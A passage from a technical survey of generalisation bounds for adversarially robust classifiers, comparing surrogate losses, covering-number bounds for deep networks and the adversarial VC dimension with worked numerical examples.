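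They give no similar limit for C, which can be large. Suppose the network has one hidden unit and the images are n points evenly spaced around a circle. As the weight vector turns, the set of images that activate the unit keeps changing, so C is at least of order n and the bound grows like √n instead of shrinking. The theorem also requires 1 < r < ∞, which excludes ℓ∞ attacks.

### Dimension dependence in deeper networks

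Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound for ReLU networks of any depth under ℓ∞ attacks. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the product of the spectral norms may be as large as s, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a constant times

s·(‖X‖_F/n + ε√(D/n)),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the sample.

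Two hidden units with weights w and −w can reproduce a linear score, since ρ(z) − ρ(−z) = z. The network class therefore contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ s/2. The linear lower bound also applies to networks, with the same main qualification that the attack term dominates in high dimension only if images keep a fixed length as D grows.

### The tree transform

Khim and Loh obtain a surrogate by giving the attacker more power. In a real attack, one perturbed image passes through the whole network. Their tree transform lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for every path from a first-layer unit to the output. Two hidden layers of two units each give four perturbed images, and two layers of a hundred units give 10,000. Each perturbation now faces a single linear function, so the dual-norm formula applies. With one hidden layer and label +1, the transformed score is

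Σⱼ uⱼρ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − sign(uⱼ)·ε‖wⱼ‖ᵣ*).

The attacker could still choose the same perturbation for every path, so the surrogate loss is never below the robust loss. If all weights are non-negative and the attack is ℓ∞, the two losses are equal, because the best attack on every path is to darken every pixel for label +1 and brighten every pixel for label −1.

The surrogate is loose when paths cancel. For example, suppose the input is x = 1 with label +1 and ε = 0.1, and the network computes 3ρ(x) − 2ρ(x). This equals x, so a real attacker can lower the score only from 1 to 0.9. The tree transform lowers the input of the first unit and raises that of the second, which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.5. With a second hidden layer that has the same weights, the network still computes x, but the transformed score becomes 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5, so a robustly classified example counts as an error under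 the surrogate. The transform lowers the score by 0.5 with one hidden layer, 2.5 with two and 8 with three, and each further layer roughly triples the drop. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, make the general criticism that the looseness grows exponentially with depth and can make the bound vacuous.

For networks with H hidden layers and images of Euclidean length at most R, Khim and Loh bound the complexity of the transformed scores by

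P·(φR + ψε)·(1 + √(2H log 2))/√n.

Here φ limits the Frobenius norm of the first layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and ψ limits the dual norm of the weights into any first-layer unit. P is the product of the later layers' limits on the sum of absolute weights into any one unit. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on width or dimension. In the example, however, each later layer multiplies P by 5 without changing the function the network computes, so P grows exponentially with depth, and faster than the damage in the surrogate.

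### The semidefinite relaxation

For networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ attacks, Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate based on a method by Raghunathan and colleagues. While the set of active hidden units stays fixed, the difference between the scores of two classes is linear in the image, so an attacker can change this difference by at most ε times the ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. Even if the set of active units changes, the attacker can change the difference by at most ε times the largest such norm over all sets.

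Finding that maximum means searching over a choice of sign for every pixel and hidden unit. The relaxation arranges the products of pairs of signs in a matrix, then allows any positive semidefinite matrix (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The relaxed problem is solvable in polynomial time. Its answer can be too high because some sets of active units may not occur at any image near x, and because the best matrix may not correspond to any choice of signs.

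Yin and colleagues then double the largest penalty for any single class, which covers every pair of classes. As in the linear case, this penalty depends on the weights but not on the image, so the complexity of the surrogate is the ordinary complexity plus a small extra term. If the absolute first-layer weights sum to at most b₁ and the Euclidean lengths of the output weight vectors sum to at most b₂, the attack adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the bound on the robust error rate. The training term is the share of examples whose margin is at most γ after subtracting the penalty.

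With all norm limits equal to 1, 60,000 images of 784 pixels and Euclidean length 10, at most 784 hidden units and ε = 0.1, the attack term is 0.0008/γ and the term that remains without an attacker is about 560/γ. Margins in this class are at most about 14, so a larger γ would count every training example as an error. At γ = 14 the second term is still about 40, so no choice of γ brings the bound below 1. Nearly all of the looseness comes from the constants and logarithms of the ordinary network bound. Mustafa and colleagues add that the result does not cover networks with two or more hidden layers.

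### A loss for one fixed attack

Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, replace the maximum with the output of one attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

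*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia and colleagues, 2018) had earlier given margin bounds for particular gradient-based attacks, in terms of the layers' spectral norms. Gao and Wang limit both the spectral norms and the ranks of the weight matrices. Gao explains in the dissertation *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models* that every network within these limits is equivalent to a shallow network composed with a low-dimensional Lipschitz function. The resulting bound does not grow with depth and depends less on width than earlier bounds.

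The tree transform and the semidefinite relaxation overestimate the robust loss, but the FGSM loss can only underestimate it, because x′ is just one point of U(x). Suppose the margin along a line of images is 1 at x and at both ends of the allowed range, but −1 halfway to one end. FGSM tests only an end point and finds no error, while an attack that takes several smaller steps may find the negative margin. Mustafa and colleagues object to assuming that the attack is known in advance, since an attacker can use any available method.

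### Bounding the risk without bounding the gap

These invented error rates for one trained network are consistent with everything above:

| Loss | Training images | New images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bounding surrogate | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Robust loss | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| FGSM loss | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A theorem that limits the surrogate's gap to 0.05 guarantees a surrogate risk of at most 0.35, and the robust risk must be lower still. However, the robust gap is 0.22, more than four times the surrogate's. The surrogate greatly overestimates the loss on the training images and is nearly exact on the new ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that surrogate bounds cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. Strictly, they do give the inequality

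robust gap ≤ surrogate gap + (surrogate training loss − robust training loss),

which is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 here. But more data need not shrink the 0.20, and in a deep network the tree transform can make it close to 1. An extreme surrogate that equals 1 on every image has no gap at all and reveals nothing about the robust gap.

The FGSM row has the opposite problem. A theorem could correctly bound the FGSM error on new images by 12% even though a stronger attack fools the network on 32% of them.

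Defenders of upper-bounding surrogates reply that a certified limit on the risk is useful in itself. Someone deploying the network in the table would mainly want to know that no attack within ε succeeds on more than 35% of new images. Yin and colleagues also point out that such surrogates are efficient to compute, whereas computing the exact robust loss requires maximising a non-concave function even with one hidden layer. To bound the risk, a direct bound on the robust gap must be added to the robust training loss, which nobody can compute exactly for large networks. Yin and colleagues accept that the certificate is not very informative about robustness unless the surrogate is close to the robust loss.

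Certification alone, though, doesn't need Rademacher complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, evaluating the surrogate on 10,000 fresh images gives its risk to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. Complexity bounds are more useful for explaining why adversarially trained networks do so much worse on new images than on training images. That explanation requires a bound on the robust losses themselves, which later work obtained for deep networks using covering numbers.

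## How do covering numbers bound the robust loss of a deep network?

The covering number of a class of robust losses is the number of functions needed to approximate every loss in the class. Dudley's integral converts this number into a bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity Rad(L̃), without requiring a formula for the worst perturbation. The covering number is difficult to bound for deep networks because the usual method assumes that the training images stay fixed.

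### Why the layer-by-layer count fails

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) gave the standard way to bound the covering number of a network without an attacker. Once the first j − 1 layers are fixed, the n training images reach layer j as n fixed vectors. The covering number for layer j is then the number of weight matrices needed to approximate every possible output on those vectors, and the logarithms of the layers' covering numbers add up to a bound for the network. An older method, layer peeling, removes the last layer and bounds the complexity of an l-layer network by that of an (l − 1)-layer one. It also treats the vectors that reach each layer as fixed.

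An attacker makes the vectors that a layer receives depend on later layers. Suppose a network computes uρ(x), where ρ is the ReLU and u is the last layer's weight, on the input x = 1 with label +1, and the attacker can change the input by at most ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers the input to 0.9 if u = 1 and raises it to 1.1 if u = −1, so changing the last layer changes what the first layer receives.

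Xiao and colleagues identify two problems with applying the usual covering argument to the robust loss. First, showing that two networks with similar weights have similar robust losses requires comparing them at two different attacked images. Second, the layer-by-layer recursion breaks because the worst image for the first l − 1 layers alone is generally not the worst image for all l layers.

### Close losses have close maxima

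An elementary inequality deals with the first failure. Let g₁ and g₂ be the losses of two networks, as functions of the image x′ in U(x). Then

|max g₁ − max g₂| ≤ max |g₁ − g₂|.

To see this, suppose g₁ has the larger maximum and attains it at x̄. The maximum of g₂ is at least g₂(x̄), so the two maxima differ by at most g₁(x̄) − g₂(x̄).

Two networks with similar weights may have worst-case inputs that are far apart. For example, let the score be wx, with x = 0, label +1 and ε = 1. The attacker moves the input to −1 when w = 0.01 and to +1 when w = −0.01, but the worst-case margin is −0.01 in both cases.

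The three bounds for deep networks described below all start from this inequality. They differ in what they cover afterwards.

### A grid over the perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues cover the attacker's choices. They write the attacked image as A(x, v), where x is the original image and v is a setting the attacker chooses from a set V. For an ℓ∞ attack, v is the perturbation and A(x, v) = x + v. If two networks have losses within ζ of each other for every training image and every v in V, then by the inequality their robust losses are also within ζ of each other.

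V is usually infinite, so Mustafa and colleagues replace it with a finite grid. This requires the loss to be Lipschitz in v, with the same constant λ for every network, image and label. They choose the grid so that every v in V lies within ζ/(2λ) of a grid point. Their main lemma is then

N∞(ζ, L̃, S) ≤ N∞(ζ/2, L, S_V),

where S is the training sample, L is the class of ordinary losses, and the enlarged sample S_V pairs every training example with every grid point. The proof splits the error in half. Moving v to the nearest grid point changes the loss by at most ζ/2, and the cover contains a function within ζ/2 of the loss at that grid point.

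The subscript ∞ means that the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any example. The root-mean-square distance would not work, because two losses could agree at almost every grid point and still differ greatly at the one the attacker picks.

The right-hand side contains no maximum over U(x), so any covering bound for ordinary losses can be inserted. The general theorem combines the lemma with Dudley's integral. For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

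R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + inf over α > 0 of [ 8α + (24/√n) ∫ from α to 1 of √(log N∞(ζ/2, L, S_V)) dζ ].

The grid can make the sample very large. For an ℓ∞ attack on D pixels, it needs at most (6ελ/ζ)^D points. With D = 784, λ = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, that is 60^784, a number with about 1,400 digits. However, the covering numbers of linear classes and norm-bounded networks depend on the sample size only through its logarithm. For 60,000 training images, the grid raises the natural logarithm of the sample size from 11 to about 3,200. Dudley's integral takes a square root, so the bound grows by a factor of roughly 17.

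This is also why a poor estimate of λ does little harm. As usual, the Lipschitz assumption excludes the 0-1 loss, so the ramp loss replaces it.

### Two square roots of the dimension

The grid makes the bound worse than the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers. Let the K-class weight matrix have Frobenius norm at most Λ, let the absolute weights for any one class sum to at most Λ₁, and let images have Euclidean length at most A. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the complexity term of Mustafa and colleagues is

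C·Λ(A + ε√D)·T/(γ√n),

where C is an unspecified constant, γ is the margin of the ramp loss, and T is log n times the square root of D·log(12εΛ₁n/γ) plus smaller logarithms.

The first √D, in A + ε√D, converts pixel changes into Euclidean length, as in the linear case, and disappears for an ℓ₂ attack. The second √D, in T, comes from the size of the grid and remains even then. It falls to √D′ if the perturbations all lie in a space of D′ dimensions, so Mustafa and colleagues suggest projecting the input onto fewer dimensions.

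In practice, the grid causes most of the increase in the term. With D = 784, n = 60,000, K = 10, A = 10, ε = 0.1, Λ = γ = 1 and Λ₁ = 28, the term is about 2.5C without an attacker. With an attacker, the longer images multiply it by 1.28 and the grid by about 19, which gives 61C.

For linear classifiers, the dual-norm formula avoids this problem, and Mustafa and colleagues accept that the earlier linear bounds are better when K is below √D, which is 28 here. Their bound is better for very large K because K appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the earlier bounds grow like K or K√K. This comparison keeps Λ fixed, but Λ grows like √K if every class has a weight vector of the same length.

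### Rotations and shears

The description A(x, v) also covers attacks other than small additive perturbations. Rotating an image by a small angle is hard to notice but can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white. An ℓ∞ ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the rotated one would then contain every possible image.

Mustafa and colleagues analyse linear transformations of the pixel coordinates, including rotations and shears. The attacker uses a 2 × 2 matrix v to determine where to read each new pixel from, and interpolates between neighbouring pixels to fill in the values. They show that the attacked image is Lipschitz in v, with a constant proportional to √D times the sum of the absolute pixel values. This large constant again appears only in a logarithm. The grid now has four dimensions instead of 784, so neither of the earlier √D factors remains. Mustafa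 and colleagues present this as the first robust generalisation bound for an attack outside the ℓₚ family.

The proof assumes that a transformation multiplies an image's Euclidean norm by at most four. Rotations satisfy this, but the set V in the theorem contains every 2 × 2 matrix with entries up to a fixed limit, and some of these magnify the image strongly. A tenfold magnification can spread one bright pixel over hundreds of positions and multiply the norm by more than six. The result therefore needs either a restriction on magnification or a larger factor.

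### The grid bound for deep networks

For a network with l layers, let sⱼ bound the spectral norm of layer j, and let aⱼ bound the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its weight vectors. The complexity term becomes

C·l·(A + ε√D)·∏sⱼ·√(Σ aⱼ²/sⱼ²)·T/(γ√n).

The bound still contains both factors of √D. The network's width appears explicitly only in a logarithm inside T. Besides affecting the norms, depth enters through the factor l and through λ, which now contains the product of the later layers' spectral norms. If those norms exceed 1, log λ grows in proportion to l, so T is of order √(lD) up to logarithms.

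Mustafa and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could reduce the grid's effect on the bound. For example, if the first layer maps the input to D′ dimensions, an additive attack can affect the rest of the network only through those dimensions, so the bound should depend on D′ instead of D. They also use a version of their lemma to obtain fast rates for smooth losses.

### A cover of the weights

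Xiao and colleagues avoid the grid by covering the weight matrices. They call the point x̄ in the inequality above an intermediate adversarial example. Given two networks, x̄ is the worst perturbed image for the one with the larger robust loss, so the difference between their robust losses is at most the difference between their ordinary losses at x̄. The argument only needs a compact perturbation set and a continuous loss, which ensure that a worst image exists.

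Suppose layer j has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ. For each layer, choose a finite set of matrices such that every allowed matrix is within τⱼ of one of them in Frobenius norm. Given a network f, let f′ be the network built from the nearest matrices. Xiao and colleagues bound the difference between f and f′ at x̄ by replacing one layer at a time.

Let the training images have length at most B, and consider an ℓ₂ attack and an activation function with slope at most 1 that maps 0 to 0. The vector that reaches layer j then has length at most (B + ε) times the product of the earlier norm limits. Replacing the layer's matrix changes its output by at most τⱼ times that length, and the later layers stretch the change by at most the product of their own limits. Adding up the changes gives

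|f(x̄) − f′(x̄)| ≤ (B + ε)·∏Mⱼ·Σ τⱼ/Mⱼ.

The argument uses only the length of x̄. The estimate holds for all images of that length at once, so it applies even though x̄ depends on both networks and on every layer.

The cost lies in the number of matrices. Layer j has hⱼhⱼ₋₁ weights, and covering a ball of radius Mⱼ in that many dimensions takes up to (3Mⱼ/τⱼ) raised to the power hⱼhⱼ₋₁. The logarithm of the cover is therefore proportional to the number of weights in the network. For a binary classifier and a loss with slope at most λ in the score, Dudley's integral gives

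Rad(L̃) ≤ (24λ/√n)·max(1, D^(1/2 − 1/p))·(B + ε)·√(Σ hⱼhⱼ₋₁ log(3l))·∏Mⱼ

under an ℓₚ attack, where B now limits the ℓₚ norm of the images. If λ = 1, p ≤ 2 and no layer, including the input, is wider than h, the bound has the order

(B + ε)·h·√(l log l)·∏Mⱼ/√n.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the power of D is √D, and it multiplies both B and ε. Xiao and colleagues prove a second version of the bound in which Mⱼ limits the sum of absolute weights into any one unit. This version has no power of D for any p, although the number of weights still depends on the input dimension. With K classes, the constant becomes 48/γ. The bound has no separate factor of K, but the K outputs of the last layer add to the number of weights.

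### How large is this bound?

For a network with three layers of width 512 and unit Frobenius norms, trained on 50,000 images of length 1 with ε = 0.03, the expression without constants is 1.03 × 512 × √(3 log 3)/√50,000, or about 4.3. A class of losses between 0 and 1 has Rademacher complexity at most 1/2 on any sample, so the bound gives no information. The full theorem, which includes a factor of 24, gives about 119 for 512 input coordinates, two hidden layers of 512 units and one output. Bringing that below 1/2 would take about 2.8 billion images.

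The attack contributes very little to this number, since the simplified expression is still 4.2 when ε = 0. For ordinary Rademacher complexity, Xiao and colleagues quote the bound of Golowich and colleagues, B√l·∏Mⱼ/√n, which is 0.008 here before constants. The simplified expression is about 540 times larger because it covers every weight separately. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)∏Mⱼ/√n, which is 0.0046 here, for some activation function and some sample. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of h√(l log l).

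Xiao and colleagues describe their bound as comparable to the ordinary one of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, whose dependence on network size lies between l^(3/2) and l^(3/2)·h. For the example, that range is 5 to 2,700, and the newer bound's factor, h√(l log l), is 930. But the newer bound contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can be much larger than the spectral norms used in the older one. A 512 × 512 rotation matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 22.6, so each such layer makes the newer bound 22.6 times larger and leaves the product of spectral norms in the older one unchanged.

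Xiao and colleagues also say that their bound is strictly tighter, by a factor of √(log n), than the bound of Awasthi and colleagues for one hidden layer. But the bound of Awasthi and colleagues given above has log 36 in place of log n, so it does not grow with log n. The two bounds have the same order apart from the choice of norms.

### A sparser cover

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the explicit factor h. They returned to the method of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which covers a layer's outputs WX instead of its weights W. The columns of X are the layer's input vectors.

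That method relies on Maurey's sparsification lemma. If the absolute entries of W sum to at most a, then W is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single non-zero entry, equal to a or −a. Drawing k of these matrices at random according to their weights and averaging them gives a matrix W′. The expected value of W′X is WX, and if X has norm at most b, at least one possible draw gives a W′X within ab/√k of WX. A layer with m units and D inputs has 2Dm single-entry matrices, which produce at most (2Dm)^k averages. Accuracy ζ requires k to be about a²b²/ζ², so the logarithm of the cover's size is about (a²b²/ζ²)·log(2Dm), where width and input dimension appear only inside the logarithm.

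With an attacker, X is no longer fixed. *Bridging the Gap* therefore defines a uniform cover, a finite set of matrices W′ whose products W′X cover all the products WX for every X that an attack could produce. The theorem bounds the robust generalisation gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

B̃·∏sⱼ·(Σ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n,

plus the usual term for an unlucky sample. Here sⱼ again bounds the spectral norm, aⱼ bounds the sum of all absolute entries of layer j, and the loss and activation functions have slope at most 1. B̃ is the greatest Euclidean length of any attacked image, so the perturbation sets can have any shape. For an ℓ∞ attack, B̃ is at most B + ε√D, with B the Euclidean length of the clean images.

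The printed proof has a gap. For every W and X, a uniform cover contains some W′ with W′X close to WX, but this W′ may depend on X. The proof takes X to be the intermediate adversarial examples for two networks, one of which contains W′, so X also depends on W′. Changing W′ changes these examples, which may then require another W′. The paper does not show that the cover contains a W′ for which W′X is close to WX on the X that results from using W′.

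Applying Maurey's lemma to W itself closes the gap. It gives a matrix W′ within a/√k of W in Frobenius norm, so the same W′ satisfies ‖W′x − Wx‖ ≤ ab/√k for every vector x of length at most b. There are still at most (2Dm)^k such matrices W′. The layer-by-layer replacement used for the weight cover then works, though keeping the spectral norms of the new matrices within their limits loses a constant factor.

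On this view, the improvement comes from the constraint on the weights. The size of a cover of a Frobenius ball grows exponentially with the number of weights, but a cover of matrices whose absolute entries have a limited sum can use sparse matrices. That sum may grow with width. In the example with unit Frobenius norms, suppose every entry of the two hidden matrices is 1/512 and every output weight is 1/√512. Each hidden matrix then has spectral norm 1, and its absolute entries sum to 512. The new bound is 7.3 before constants and logarithms, which is higher than the 4.3 from the weight cover. If the hidden matrices are instead diagonal with entries 1/√512, their Frobenius norms are still 1, but the new bound falls to 0.014.

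*Bridging the Gap* matches the ordinary bound in the first version of the paper by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, though it claims to match the best one. The second version replaces the sum of absolute entries with a sum of Euclidean lengths, and its proof rescales the cover according to the data, which an attacker can change. For the dense matrices above, the two versions' bounds differ by a factor of 22.6 per layer, a difference that Xiao, Sun and colleagues regard as minor.

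The theorem shows that the upper bounds for standard and robust generalisation have nearly the same form. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that the two have nearly identical complexity, because two quantities with the same upper bound can still differ greatly, particularly when the bound is far above both.

### Comparing the three bounds

| | Mustafa and colleagues (2022) | Xiao and colleagues (2026) | Xiao and colleagues (2024) |
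|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Robust ramp loss | Robust loss, Lipschitz in the score | Robust loss, Lipschitz in the score |
| Attack | Any with a Lipschitz description A(x, v) | ℓₚ balls | Any with attacked images of bounded length |
| Norms | Spectral, and sums of Euclidean lengths | Frobenius, or absolute weights into one unit | Spectral, and sums of absolute entries |
| Depth factor for similar layers | l², if spectral norms exceed 1 | √(l log l) | l^(3/2) |
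| Explicit width factor | Logarithmic | h | Logarithmic |
| Dimension factor, ℓ∞ attack | √D on ε, and √D from the grid | √D on B + ε for Frobenius norms; input counts towards h | √D on ε, otherwise logarithmic |

All three bounds apply to networks of any depth and to the robust loss itself, unlike the surrogate bounds. The depth factors omit constants and most logarithms. Comparing them does not rank the bounds, because the norms in each row measure a different quantity.

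*Bridging the Gap* argues that its bound is always smaller than that of Mustafa and colleagues, because the sum of absolute entries is at most √D times the sum of Euclidean lengths and the older bound already contains √(lD). But for a hidden layer, the factor depends on the layer's width, not the number of pixels, so the comparison could reverse for a network with hidden layers much wider than lD.

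Mustafa and colleagues (July 2022) call their bounds the first for deep networks that apply directly to the adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues (June 2026) call theirs the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks, and they cite neither Mustafa and colleagues nor *Bridging the Gap*. The publication dates don't settle which result came first, because Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2021 manuscript with the same title as the 2026 paper. *Bridging the Gap*, which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, places the manuscript first and Mustafa and colleagues second.

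### Bounding only the attacker's contribution

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, a preprint dated April 2026, bounds the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity. The robust loss on an example equals the ordinary loss plus the largest increase that the attacker can cause. Let Υ be the class of these increases, with one function for each setting of the weights. The complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities, so

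|Rad(L̃) − Rad(L)| ≤ Rad(Υ).

For linear scores, the increase on every example is ε times a norm of the weights, and Rad(Υ) shrinks like 1/√n. Chu obtains that rate whenever the increase is the same at every training point. In a deep network the increase generally varies between points, so Chu instead bounds Rad(Υ) by the largest average increase. With activation and loss functions of slope at most 1, this is at most ε∏‖Wⱼ‖, where ‖Wⱼ‖ is the most that layer j can stretch a vector. This bound does not depend explicitly on width, depth or n, so it does not shrink as the number of training examples grows.

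For the three-layer example, the attacker adds at most 0.03 to the ordinary complexity. This is far below 4.3, and the weight-cover expression without constants would need about a billion images to fall to 0.03. The simple bound is small here because the attack is small and the norms are 1. For losses between 0 and 1, both complexities lie between 0 and 1/2, so the bound becomes uninformative once the product of the norms reaches 1/(2ε), about 17, however much data there is.

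Chu describes the result as replacing the rate 1/√n with a budget ε of order n^(−1/D). This description fits only a separate theorem in the preprint, in which ε measures the distance between two distributions, because an attacker's ε does not shrink as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the true distribution lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the training sample. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this assumption, the ordinary generalisation gap is at most the concave certificate of the worst function in the class. To construct the certificate, Chu plots the largest increase in loss at any training point against the distance the point moves, and takes the lowest concave curve above that plot.

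The certificate does not require the loss to be Lipschitz or differentiable, and it can be smaller than a Lipschitz bound. For example, if each input to a layer of sigmoid units can change by up to t, each output can change by at most 1, while the Lipschitz bound of t/4 grows without limit as t increases. For small t, the certificate nearly equals the Lipschitz bound.

The assumption about the distance is much harder to satisfy. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(−1/D) is 0.986, and halving it would take 2^784 times as many images. Chu motivates the theorem with a network the size of GPT-3, for which a traditional complexity term is about 365 with a billion samples. Chu uses D = 12,288 for that network, so a billion samples reduce n^(−1/D) only from 1 to 0.998.

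## What is the adversarial VC dimension, and when is it finite?

Covering-number bounds for deep networks do not apply directly to the 0-1 loss. VC bounds do, because they count error patterns, and with an attacker the relevant patterns are those of the robust 0-1 losses. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined a VC dimension for these patterns, the adversarial VC dimension. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for guarantees that hold with high probability over the sample.)

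### Corrupted hypotheses

Cullina and colleagues describe the attacker as a relation, the set of pairs (x, x′) such that the attacker may replace x with x′. U(x) is the set of every x′ paired with x. It can be a norm ball, but the definition doesn't require a distance. If every input is paired only with itself, there is no attack. Adding pairs strengthens the attacker and never lowers a classifier's robust risk.

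For a classifier h with outputs +1 and −1, the corrupted hypothesis outputs +1 at x if h is +1 on all of U(x), and −1 if h is −1 on all of U(x). If h takes both values on U(x), the corrupted hypothesis outputs a third symbol, ⊥, which counts as an error whatever the label. For example, if an attacker can move points on a line by up to ε = 0.1, the corrupted version of a threshold classifier outputs ⊥ within 0.1 of the cut-off and agrees with the original elsewhere. The ordinary 0-1 loss of the corrupted hypothesis equals the robust loss of h, so the standard proofs apply directly to the corrupted class.

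The usual definition of shattering does not apply when there are three possible outputs, so Cullina and colleagues use patterns of errors instead. Given n labelled examples, each h produces a pattern showing on which of them an attack succeeds. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest n for which some choice of examples and labels yields all 2ⁿ patterns. Without an attacker, changing a label only swaps errors and correct answers on that example, so the definition gives the ordinary VC dimension d. With an attacker, the choice of labels matters because ⊥ is an error under both labels.

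Let a be the adversarial VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, a robust empirical risk minimiser has excess robust risk at most η once the sample size reaches

C·(a log(a/η) + log(1/δ))/η²

for a universal constant C. The proof combines the standard theorem with Massart's and Sauer's lemmas, and chaining would remove the factor log(a/η).

### Halfspaces keep their dimension

A halfspace classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − b. Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension of the class of halfspace classifiers equals its ordinary VC dimension, D + 1, for attacks of any radius in any ℓᵣ norm with r ≥ 1. Schmidt and colleagues had raised the sample complexity of this class as an open question.

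The upper bound uses the dual-norm formula. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can scale w to have dual norm 1. The attack then lowers every margin by ε, so it fails on example i if and only if the clean margin mᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − b) exceeds ε.

The margins are linear in the D + 1 numbers that make up w and b, so the vector (m₁, …, mₙ) always lies in a subspace of dimension at most D + 1. With n = D + 2 examples, some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that Σvᵢ ≥ 0. No halfspace can resist the attack on exactly the examples with vᵢ > 0. If one did, mᵢ − ε would be positive on those examples and at most zero on the others, so Σvᵢ(mᵢ − ε) would be positive. But Σvᵢmᵢ = 0, so the sum equals −εΣvᵢ, which is at most zero. The class therefore always misses a pattern and cannot shatter D + 2 examples.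 Constant classifiers add no new patterns, because a halfspace with a distant boundary makes the same predictions on the sample.

The lower bound uses D + 1 points that ordinary halfspaces shatter, all labelled +1. The attack then has the same effect as shifting the boundary by ε. The class contains every shifted boundary, so it still produces all the patterns.

For images of 784 pixels, a = 785. The explicit form of the bound, 2√(2a log(en/a)/n), is 0.75 for 60,000 training images and 0.23 for a million. It does not depend on ε or the weight norms, and unlike the norm-based bounds, it does not improve when the training margins are large.

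Schmidt and colleagues showed that an attack makes two Gaussian distributions harder to tell apart. This is consistent with the theorem because the VC bound covers the worst distribution, which already requires on the order of D examples without an attacker. An attack can make an easy distribution harder to learn without changing the worst case.

### Smaller and larger dimensions

The general theorem for halfspaces allows attacks of unlimited size in some directions, and each independent direction of this kind lowers the adversarial VC dimension by one. If an attacker can overwrite one pixel with any number, every halfspace that puts weight on that pixel outputs ⊥ on all images, so the useful ones are halfspaces in the other D − 1 pixels. If the attacker can overwrite every pixel, only constant classifiers are ever robust, and the dimension is 1. Gourdeau finds a similar drop for the exact-in-the-ball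 loss, where an attacker who can flip D − 1 bits of a D-bit string reduces the VC dimension of the robust losses to at most 2 for any class. The learner then needs few examples to approach the best classifier, but under the constant-in-the-ball loss this is because nearly all classifiers are equally bad.

By contrast, Cullina and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension d = 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is at least D. The inputs are the points of a D-dimensional integer grid. Each hypothesis labels one grid point +1 and all others −1. No hypothesis outputs +1 on two points, so d = 1. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 1 makes a hypothesis output ⊥ on the block of 3^D points centred on its +1 point.

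In two dimensions, take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled −1. An attack succeeds when the marked point differs from the example by at most 1 in each coordinate. Four hypotheses produce all four patterns:

| Marked point | Attack on (−1, 1) | Attack on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | succeeds | succeeds |
| (1, 0) | fails | succeeds |
| (0, 1) | succeeds | fails |
| (1, 1) | fails | fails |

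In D dimensions, example i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 elsewhere, and the marked points are the 2^D strings of zeros and ones. The attack on example i succeeds exactly when the marked point has a 0 in coordinate i.

Cullina and colleagues conclude that an adversary can slow convergence to the best hypothesis, which is true of some robust empirical risk minimisers. Suppose D = 100, each of the 100 examples is equally likely, and the sample has size 50. A minimiser may mark the point with a 1 in the coordinates of the sampled examples and a 0 elsewhere. Its training error under attack is zero, but its robust risk is at least one half. The learning problem is still easy, because a hypothesis that marks a distant point has zero robust risk and can be chosen without data.

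In this example, one perturbation out of 3^D causes each error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs classes whose robust losses have arbitrarily large VC dimension when even such rare perturbations can cause an error. The dimension falls to 1 if an example counts as an error only when more than a certain fraction of random perturbations fool the classifier.

### A test for finiteness

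The margin set of h is the set of inputs where its corrupted version outputs ⊥. Let d′ be the VC dimension of the margin sets of a class. If the attacker may leave x unchanged, an attack on (x, y) succeeds exactly when h(x) ≠ y or x lies in the margin set. The ordinary predictions and the margin set together therefore fix the error pattern, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to

(en/d)^d · (en/d′)^d′.

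This is less than 2ⁿ once n exceeds about 4.7(d + d′), so the adversarial VC dimension is finite whenever d and d′ are. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that under this condition a proper learner succeeds for every distribution, and notes that linear classifiers under ℓₚ-ball perturbations satisfy it.

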